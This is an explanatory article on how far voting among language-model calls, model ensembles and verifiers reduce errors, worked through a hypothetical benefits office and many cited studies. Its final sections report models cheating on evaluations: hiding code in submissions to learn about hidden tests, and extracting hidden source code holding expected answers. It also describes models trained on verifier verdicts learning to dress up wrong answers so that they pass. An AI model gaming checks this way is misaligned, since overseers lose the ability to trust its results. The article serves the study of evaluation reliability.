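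*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies a method much like MAKER to business tasks. Six Sigma is a quality standard from manufacturing that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a task into small actions and has several models carry out each one, usually producing five outputs in total. Because the outputs are texts, a program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar ones. If the largest group has at least 60% of the outputs, a language model picks the best one from that group. Otherwise the system generates four more outputs at a time, up to 13 in total.

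Grouping answers by similarity lets "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. It could also group different answers together, since sentences that differ only by a "not" or a single digit can be rated very similar. The language model that picks from the group would then choose between them, and the vote would not protect against a wrong choice.

The researchers describe using the system for checking financial documents, routing customer complaints and analysing contracts. In one example, the system took eight actions to compare an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract, and found an overcharge of $234.18. All five outputs agreed on each of the first six actions, but one output added up a column wrongly in the seventh. In another example, the models split three to two over whether a security problem was "critical" or "high". Extra votes settled on "critical", and the disagreement prompted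 a human review. This is a sensible use of voting, although nobody can be certain which label was right.

Patel and colleagues report that a single call was wrong on 5% of actions, five votes on 0.11%, and their full system on 3.4 in a million. They call this a 14,700-fold improvement, at 80% lower cost than using expensive reasoning models. However, they explain in an appendix that the error rates follow directly from the formula for independent votes, and they do not give the number of actions they tested. The 3.4 figure is the Six Sigma standard and doesn't match the formula, which gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 votes with a 5% error rate.

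The calculation assumes that calls with different random seeds make independent errors. A seed is the number that determines a model's random choices, so changing it only draws another answer from the same model. But Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between errors from the same model, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that the calls always fail together. Varying the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, reduced the correlation to 0.18, and using different families of models reduced it to about 0.08. The researchers also derive an upper limit on the error rate for correlated votes, which gives the following results when applied to their own figures.

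| Votes per action | Correlation between errors | Errors per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0 | about 1,160 |
| 13 | 0 | about 1 |
| 13 | 0.08 | up to about 4,000 |
| 13 | 0.18 | up to about 9,000 |
| 13 | 0.42 | up to about 21,000 |

The true rates may be lower than these limits, but the researchers' analysis cannot guarantee anything close to 3.4. Their claim that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 comes from a mistake in rearranging the formula. For 13 votes, the correct limit is about 0.00005.

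The system also rarely takes 13 votes. It starts with five and accepts an answer that has three of them, so three identical mistakes are enough to end the vote. In the worst case behind the formula, where wrong votes always agree, this rule alone would leave about 1,160 errors per million. In the examples, the system asked for more votes after splits of three to two and even four to one, although its published rule would not require this. But if it accepted any answer with four votes out of five, there would still be about 30 errors per million.

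The share of contested votes, about 11% across the three business tasks, does seem to come from actual use. If each model were wrong on 5% of actions and errors were independent, two or more of the five votes would be wrong on only 2.3% of actions. The models may therefore have been wrong more than 5% of the time, or many actions may have had no clear answer. In the contract example, four of the 13 final votes differed from the answer the researchers considered correct, so the average error rate is a poor guide to errors on the hardest clauses.

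Patel and colleagues concede that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. An office would most want help with these tasks. To confirm an error rate of 3.4 per million directly, people would have to check about a million actions and find only three or four mistakes. For ambiguous actions, they would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake.

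## What happens when the models make the same mistakes?

Voting removes errors that differ from one call to the next, but an error that most calls share wins the vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, the chance of a right result falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

Suppose that one claim in 200 at the benefits office, 500 in all, contains a point that the model misreads nine times out of ten, always in the same way, such as taking a yearly bonus for monthly pay. With one call per decision, the office gets 450 of these claims wrong. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that to 499, and a larger lead raises it to practically all 500. The same three-vote lead cuts the scattered errors to about one claim a year. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would if the calls erred independently.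 In this example, correlated errors set a minimum error rate that extra votes cannot lower.

The floor matters more in a chain. If a process contains one such step per million on average, a million-step run has a 37% chance of containing none, and no choice of *k* can raise its chance of success above 37%. A 95% chance of success would require at most one such step in about 20 million. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a model met this standard, somebody would have to check about 58 million steps and find no such step. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when failures have to be extremely rare, experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for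 assuming independence are too weak.

### Programs written separately

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

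Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer had checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgotten that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

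Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had limited their original conclusion to one small program and acknowledged that voting might still help, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with language models that write and run code. Five agent systems, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

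Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the 387 came from a single bad program, which two good ones can easily outvote. Voting removed every failure in 68% of the groups. The remaining groups failed on about 416 inputs each, and none on more than 419, which suggests a common cause. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one sometimes contains them.

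### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random guessing would have produced 33% and 13%, though some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more accurate model therefore makes fewer errors, but other accurate models are more likely to share the ones it still makes.

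The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so a good ranking would also have excluded them. But when one model wrongly ranks an applicant low, other models may make the same mistake.

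A test of legal knowledge is closer to the work of a benefits office. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the right answer received at least one vote but lost.

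### How many votes is a panel worth?

Correlation makes a panel less informative than its size suggests, and a formula from survey statistics measures by how much. Suppose *n* voters have the same error rate, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*. If one voter's error has variance *v*, the share of wrong votes among *n* independent voters has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would give the same variance:

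*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

As the panel grows, the number of independent votes it is worth approaches 1/*ρ* but never exceeds it. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics. In its example, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. At the same correlation, a thousand attempts would be worth only 3.3.

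*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured the effective number of votes for nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent votes. On the other two, they were worth 2.35 and 2.48.

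The panel was right on 72.0% of the main dataset, only 0.2 percentage points more than the best of its nine models alone. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges made the same kinds of errors but made them independently, allowing for the difficulty of the items, and it was right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the real panel did worse than its best member and fell 14 and 8 points short of the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

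Unanimity was also much weaker evidence that an answer was correct than it appeared. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many of the items were ambiguous. Some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable readings that most people did not share. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent votes. People's errors were also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimated that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, based on ten labels drawn for each item.

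The newer *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a slightly better result. Ten models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes their ten votes worth about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies, as Kim and colleagues had found for multiple-choice questions.

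### When every model is wrong

The effective number of votes depends on how often pairs of models fail together, so it doesn't show how often the whole panel does. Imagine two panels of three models, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 2 | 2 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 2 | 0 |
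| Questions the majority gets wrong | 2 | 6 |

In panel A, all three models get the same two questions wrong. In panel B, each pair of models fails together on a different two questions. The correlation between any two models is 0.11 in both panels, so the panels have the same effective number of votes. But the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every member of an ensemble is wrong, is 2% in panel A and zero in panel B.

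Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that with three or more models, no calculation based only on pairs of models can determine the co-failure rate, *β*. Any method that picks one of the models' answers must fail when all of them are wrong, so it can be right on at most a share 1 − *β* of cases, whether it takes a vote or uses a program to choose the best model for each question. A method can also fall short of this limit. Panel B could in principle get every question right, but its majority is wrong on six.

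A low correlation between errors could easily mislead the benefits office. If the model misreads the 500 difficult claims in the way described and is right on 99% of all decisions, the correlation between the errors of two calls is only 0.04. Three votes are then worth about 2.8 independent ones, but 499 of the 500 difficult claims still come out wrong.

Chen measured the co-failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, or 5.2%. A perfect method of choosing among their answers could therefore have reached 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer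 key can also make every model appear to fail, so a few such mistakes could noticeably inflate the rate.

The co-failure rate also depends on how a question is asked. When Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10, or 12.7%. With only a few options, at least one of many models is likely to pick the right one by luck. This may be why the earlier *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models failed on only 160 of more than 12,000 questions, most of which would have had about ten options. A model that reads payslips has no list of possible incomes to choose from, so a multiple-choice test would probably understate how often all the models get the same claim wrong.

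### Asking again, or in different words

Asking the same model again works when its mistakes are random. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites the best-known success, in which majority voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Different attempts went wrong in different places, so the right answer came up more often than any particular wrong one.

Voting over repeated calls can also make results worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), language models checked mathematical solutions step by step. On one measure, with altered test material, voting reduced the score of GPT-OSS 20B from 76.3% to 32.0%. The model usually applied a wrong rule, and voting removed the occasional samples in which it did not. Voting was more useful after the researchers trained a model for the task, because its remaining errors were less systematic.

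Voting has so far produced only small gains in reading documents. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents. Taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Varying the requests raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same 30 items, but showed no reliable benefit on a further 93. Voting corrected some wrong answers and overruled some right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

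Other attempts to vary the prompt did no better. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94. *Model Capability Dominates* describes giving each voter a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Changing the prompt moved the score by at most about two points, while using a stronger model added eight.

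Rephrasing can still help when the wording or layout causes the mistake, as probably happened at move 10,241 of the million-step puzzle. Red-flagging helps only when a mistake leaves visible signs. If the model doesn't know that a bonus is paid yearly, it will probably give a wrong answer that looks normal, however the office words the question.

### Asking different models

Using different models reduces the correlation between errors more than changing the prompt does. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently, while voting in groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt or programming language made little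 difference. Failures were even more correlated on the unusual inputs where an office would most want a second opinion, such as the largest values a program had to handle.

Yet the single-model groups were more reliable overall, solving 94% of problems compared with 91% for the mixed groups, probably because more of them came from stronger models. Chen found a similar conflict between diversity and quality. Across 455 combinations of three models, a majority vote did worse on average than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. The gap was about ten points on the harder questions. When the models were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

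Models from different companies may also still make the same mistakes. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that selecting answers by agreement among independently trained models can outperform using models trained to score reasoning steps. But it too identifies low correlation between errors as the decisive condition. An office would therefore have to test candidate models on its own claims, using answers its staff had checked, and choose models that are similarly accurate but wrong on different claims.

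### Giving the voters different evidence

Using different models does not help when all of them lack the same fact, such as a partner's departure. The office then needs another source of evidence, such as the letter that mentions the departure or a current record of who lives at the address.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested this remedy on computer programs. Seven language models read 3,241 programs and voted on whether each was correct. Shu then replaced one of the votes with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. In the main comparison, the replacement barely changed the effective number of votes. But accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote from the winning side in every four-to-three split.

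Using the test result alone, without the models, was better still, at 87.6%. This was partly because the check used some of the same tests that defined which programs were correct. Even so, the result suggests that one good source of evidence can be more useful than a panel of models. An office that can look up a salary in a reliable payroll record has little reason to have models vote on what a blurred payslip says. But if the payroll record is wrong, every model that uses it will repeat the error.

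### Checking only the close votes

Extra evidence often takes money or staff time to gather, so an office might want to use it only where the models disagree. Shu's method needed the test result for just 16.2% of programs, because replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the margin is a single vote. Errors were more frequent among these close votes, but 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on the other programs, where the method could not correct them.

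Whether close votes are the best ones to check depends on how badly the voters fail together. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated this for an idealised panel of nine voters who answer yes or no. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten something, such as a false document, misleads them all. A checker who is wrong 2% of the time reviews about a quarter of the cases.

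| Voters' error rate when misled | Wrong after checking close votes | Wrong after checking random cases | Wrong after checking the most valuable cases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

At an error rate of 80%, close votes are the most valuable cases to check. At 90%, checking them is worse than checking at random, and it is best to start with unanimous votes. At that rate, the false document usually produces a large majority, and 24% of unanimous decisions are wrong. An office can't tell from the votes alone which situation it is in. Its staff would have to check some decisions at every margin, including unanimous ones, to see where the errors are.

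Finding mistakes that the models share could take a lot of checking. In the benefits office, the model misreads the difficult point nine times out of ten, so the first three votes are all wrong on about 364 of the 500 difficult claims. These errors are among roughly 970,000 unanimous decisions a year. Staff who checked unanimous decisions at random would find about one such error in every 2,700 decisions.

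## How does a verifier reduce errors, and what limits it?

A verifier judges each answer separately, so it can reject a wrong answer that every call gave and accept a right one that would have lost a vote. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model attempted a set of competition problems thousands of times and produced a right answer at least once for 98% of them, but majority voting chose the right answer for only about 43%.

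### How acceptance changes the odds

Two numbers describe a verifier. The true-acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a share *q* of all answers is right. The right answers that the verifier accepts then make up *qt* of the total, and the wrong ones make up (1 − *q*)*f*. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

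*q*/(1 − *q*) × *t*/*f*.

The first factor is the odds that the answer is right before the check, so acceptance multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*. Aksu's *Odds Law* is named after this rule. If *t* and *f* are equal, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. If *f* is zero, every accepted answer is right, even if the model that produced it is poor.

Without voting, the benefits office gets 90.4% of its 100,000 claims right and about 9,560 wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of the right claims and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts about 85,920 right claims and 1,910 wrong ones. The odds that a claim is right rise from about 9.5 to 1 before the check to about 45 to 1 among accepted claims, so 97.8% of the accepted claims are right. The verifier sends the other 12,170 claims, about 12%, back to staff.

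Staff would find an error in 63% of the claims sent back, compared with fewer than 10% of claims picked at random. The verifier therefore helps staff find errors, even though it misses a fifth of them. But about 4,520 of the claims it sends back were right, and those families wait for no reason. Lowering *f* from 20% to 10% would halve the number of wrong claims that pass. Raising *t* to 100% would leave that number unchanged but spare staff the 4,520 reviews of correct claims.

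A verifier that rejects right answers does the most damage when nobody reviews the rejected answers. In one of Iyengar's tests, an agent wrote fixes for software faults and a language model judged them. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When the system discarded every fix that the judge rated below 50%, the share of faults fixed fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes had been right.

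In a long chain, someone must also decide how often to check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later trace. Without any feedback, the number of calls per step has to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, much as the required lead does in first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting. A perfect check on every step removes that growth.

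Checking every step may still be wasteful. Suppose a perfect check costs as much as one call, and a failed check means redoing all the work since the last one. With *m* steps between checks, the average cost per step is (*m* + 1)/(*m* × *p*^*m*) calls. At *p* = 0.99, this is 2.02 calls when checking every step, 1.22 when checking every ten steps and 2.76 when checking every hundred. A claim takes ten steps, so the office could sensibly check once per claim. Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for the best interval. In their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the formula correctly predicted the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried.

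### Several verifiers in a row

The office could require several verifiers to accept a claim. If their errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is right. In Aksu's example, a model is right 55% of the time, and each verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Requiring five such verifiers to accept an answer raises reliability above 99.9% with a few dozen calls, whereas voting alone would need about 1,400.

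Verifiers from the same family of models are unlikely to be independent, for the same reasons that voters are not. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) replaces the single rate *f* with a separate rate *a* for each wrong answer, which is the chance that a verifier of this kind accepts that answer. If the verifiers never reject right answers, *k* acceptances multiply the odds of being right by 1 divided by the average of *a*^*k*. This multiplier is (1/*f*)^*k*, as in Aksu's rule, when *a* is the same for every wrong answer. When *a* varies, the multiplier is smaller from the second verifier on, because the errors that pass the first are mostly those that verifiers of this kind tend to accept.

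Suppose one in ten of the office's wrong claims contains an error that no such verifier notices, and each verifier accepts one in nine of the other wrong claims. The false-acceptance rate is still 20%, so a single verifier performs as before. The table assumes that each verifier independently accepts 95% of right claims.

| Verifiers that must all accept | Right claims sent back | Wrong claims accepted if errors are independent | Wrong claims accepted with the shared blind spot |
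|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,520 | 1,910 | 1,910 |
| 2 | 8,820 | 380 | 1,060 |
| 3 | 12,900 | 76 | 970 |
| 5 | 20,460 | 3 | 956 |

No matter how many verifiers the office adds, 956 wrong claims will pass. After the third, each additional verifier does almost nothing except send back more correct claims.

Correlation between verifiers can greatly reduce reliability even without a complete blind spot. In Han's main example, half the answers are right to begin with, verifiers accept 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. After five verifiers, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected with independent verifiers. After ten, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected. In another example, where the verifiers also tend to agree in rejecting certain right answers, reliability peaks at 78.7% with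 five verifiers and falls to 62.3% with twenty.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so these figures show what correlation can do, not how strong it is in practice. Han cites some evidence that it can be strong. In work by Tsui, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. An office should therefore test a verifier on errors its own model has made, since the verifier may do much better on planted errors.

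Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding the ceiling takes many more. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could hardly distinguish a verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors, and so had a ceiling, from one that accepted the same errors 97% of the time and had none. Fifty verdicts distinguished them clearly. Aksu also proves that no series of verifiers can do better than the best decision based on the evidence they all read. As with voting, new evidence is therefore likely to help the office more than another verifier reading the same evidence.

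The office could instead accept a claim when most of several LLM judges, which are language models used as verifiers or graders, approve it. Iyengar shows that, given enough attempts at each task, this makes accepted answers less reliable whenever it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls therefore changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of science questions, they lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer judges may do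 better, but an office could not have known in advance whether the extra calls would help, as on GPQA, or make little difference, as on MATH-500.

### Trying again until the verifier accepts

The office might ask the model to redo the 12,170 rejected claims so that staff don't have to. If every claim were equally hard, this would work fairly well. The verifier would accept most of the new attempts, 97.8% of the accepted ones would be right, and the office would pay about 265 more claims wrongly. Further attempts would not raise the share of right answers among accepted claims above 97.8%, because the same verifier checks each one.

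Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when some researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by retrying until they passed a test. They also found that extra attempts could make results worse, because tasks vary in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, on which an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

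Suppose the model in the benefits office always gets 5,000 of the claims wrong and gets 95.2% of the others right. The overall success rate is still 90.4%. The table assumes that the verifier judges each attempt afresh, with the same acceptance rates as before.

| Attempts allowed | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Claims left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,920 | 1,910 | 12,170 |
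| 2 | 93,310 | 2,790 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 93,940 | 3,440 | 2,620 |
| 10 | 94,000 | 5,460 | 540 |
| No limit | 94,000 | 6,000 | 0 |

A second attempt is probably worthwhile, since it settles about 7,390 more claims correctly and 880 more wrongly. But going from three attempts to ten settles only 60 more claims correctly and about 2,020 more wrongly. An office that tracked only how many claims still needed staff would think the process was improving steadily. Extra attempts would do less harm if the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same answer, provided the model kept repeating its mistake in the same form.

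Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on programming problems, using a small set of tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check which programs were correct. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if attempts were free. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The models are old and the exact limits depend on the tasks, but the same effect will occur wherever some tasks are too hard for the model and the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. The verifier should also become stricter as the number of attempts grows. In Iyengar's test on software fixes, the best policy was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

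Retrying cannot fully make up for a weak model either. For some weaker models that Stroebl and colleagues tested, programs that passed the small set of tests were right less often than single, unchecked programs from GPT-4o. The odds rule accounts for this because a weak model starts from lower odds. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a similar formula and warns that heavy sampling can fill training data with wrong answers that happened to pass.

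A stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same tests, which accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest models, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If the tests accepted every right program, passing them would multiply the odds that a program is right by about 67 for Vicuna-7B but only about 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more likely to be right, because it makes far fewer mistakes, but the verifier contributes much less. An office that replaces its model therefore has to measure again how often its verifier accepts wrong work.

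### What an acceptance establishes

Verifiers also differ in what their acceptance proves. The table runs roughly from the most exact to the least.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The assumptions, or what the conclusion was meant to say |
| Comparison with a record | Two records agree | Both records, or the assumption that they concern the same person |
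| Software test | The program gave the expected results for the inputs tried | The results for other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
| LLM judge | A model found the answer acceptable | Anything the model overlooks |
| Person | A person found the answer acceptable | Anything the person overlooks or has no time to check |

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle because it never accepts an invalid proof. It may reject a valid proof or fail to finish checking it, but then the model can try again. They class tests and LLM judges as imperfect verifiers, and trying again with these carries the risks described above.

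Little of the benefits office's work takes the form of a proof, so comparing figures with records is usually the closest it can get to an exact check. A program can compare a date of birth with the population register, or a salary with what the employer reported to the tax authority. Agreement is strong evidence that both figures are right if they come from separate sources, but it is no evidence if one was copied from the other.

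A test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a program had to pick out the positive numbers from a list. One solution also wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

LLM judges can assess things that no rule captures, such as whether a letter answers the claimant's question, but this also makes their approval weaker evidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack mathematical arguments made with another, points out that a failed attack doesn't certify an argument. If both models accept the same false intermediate result, neither will find the error.

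People are no more exact than LLM judges, and they are slower. But an employee can phone the claimant and ask who lives at the address, which gives the office evidence not in the file. An employee may also notice that the office is asking the wrong question.

Even an exact check covers only what somebody specified. Suppose a program confirms that the household income equals the sum of the payslips, that every salary matches the tax record and that the payment follows from the formula. A claim that still counts the wages of a partner who has moved out passes all three checks, because nobody specified a check on who belongs to the household.

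### When the tests are wrong

People also write faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which models repair faults in open-source software. A repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the model cannot see. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier collection, and left out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

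OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 remaining problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not mentioned. The other 5.1% had other flaws.

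One test tried to load a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the description, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it had chosen a different name. In another problem, the original programmers had repaired three faults together and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, so it is not an estimate for the whole set. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 problems were still flawed after three experts had reviewed each one. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so these problems may well account for much of the remaining 19.1%. A verifier that uses such tests has a very low true-acceptance rate on certain tasks. Neither better models nor more attempts will reveal that the tests are at fault, so somebody has to read the rejected answers.

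Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name, which the description did not give. The model's written reasoning supplied the name from memory of the software's release notes and predicted that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. The model passed because it had information about what the programmers had done, which a developer facing a new fault could not have.

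### Answers that pass without being right

A model can also pass by attacking the check itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated before.

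The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable, since the model did not do the task, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving these attempts out removes data on some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR could read the model's reasoning, but an office that sees only the verdicts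 would have counted every undetected case as a success.

A verifier can lose its value even without a deliberate attack. Its false-acceptance rate is measured on the errors the model made at the time of testing. If somebody then trains the model on the verdicts, or generates many answers and keeps the one that scores best, the process favours any answer that passes, including wrong ones. The remaining errors are increasingly the kind the verifier misses, so the old rate no longer applies. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task.

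Suppose the office trains its model on the verifier's verdicts. The model gets no better at deciding claims, but it learns to present half of the errors the verifier used to catch in a form that passes. The false-acceptance rate rises from 20% to 60%, and the number of wrong claims accepted triples to about 5,740. The number of claims sent back falls from 12,170 to about 8,350, so managers who watched only the rejections would think the model had improved.

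Choosing the answer with the highest score carries a similar risk, because the result depends on the few answers at the top of the scale. Iyengar tested this with a score that combined the ratings of many verifiers. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, worse than the 46% to 49% with a single judge call.

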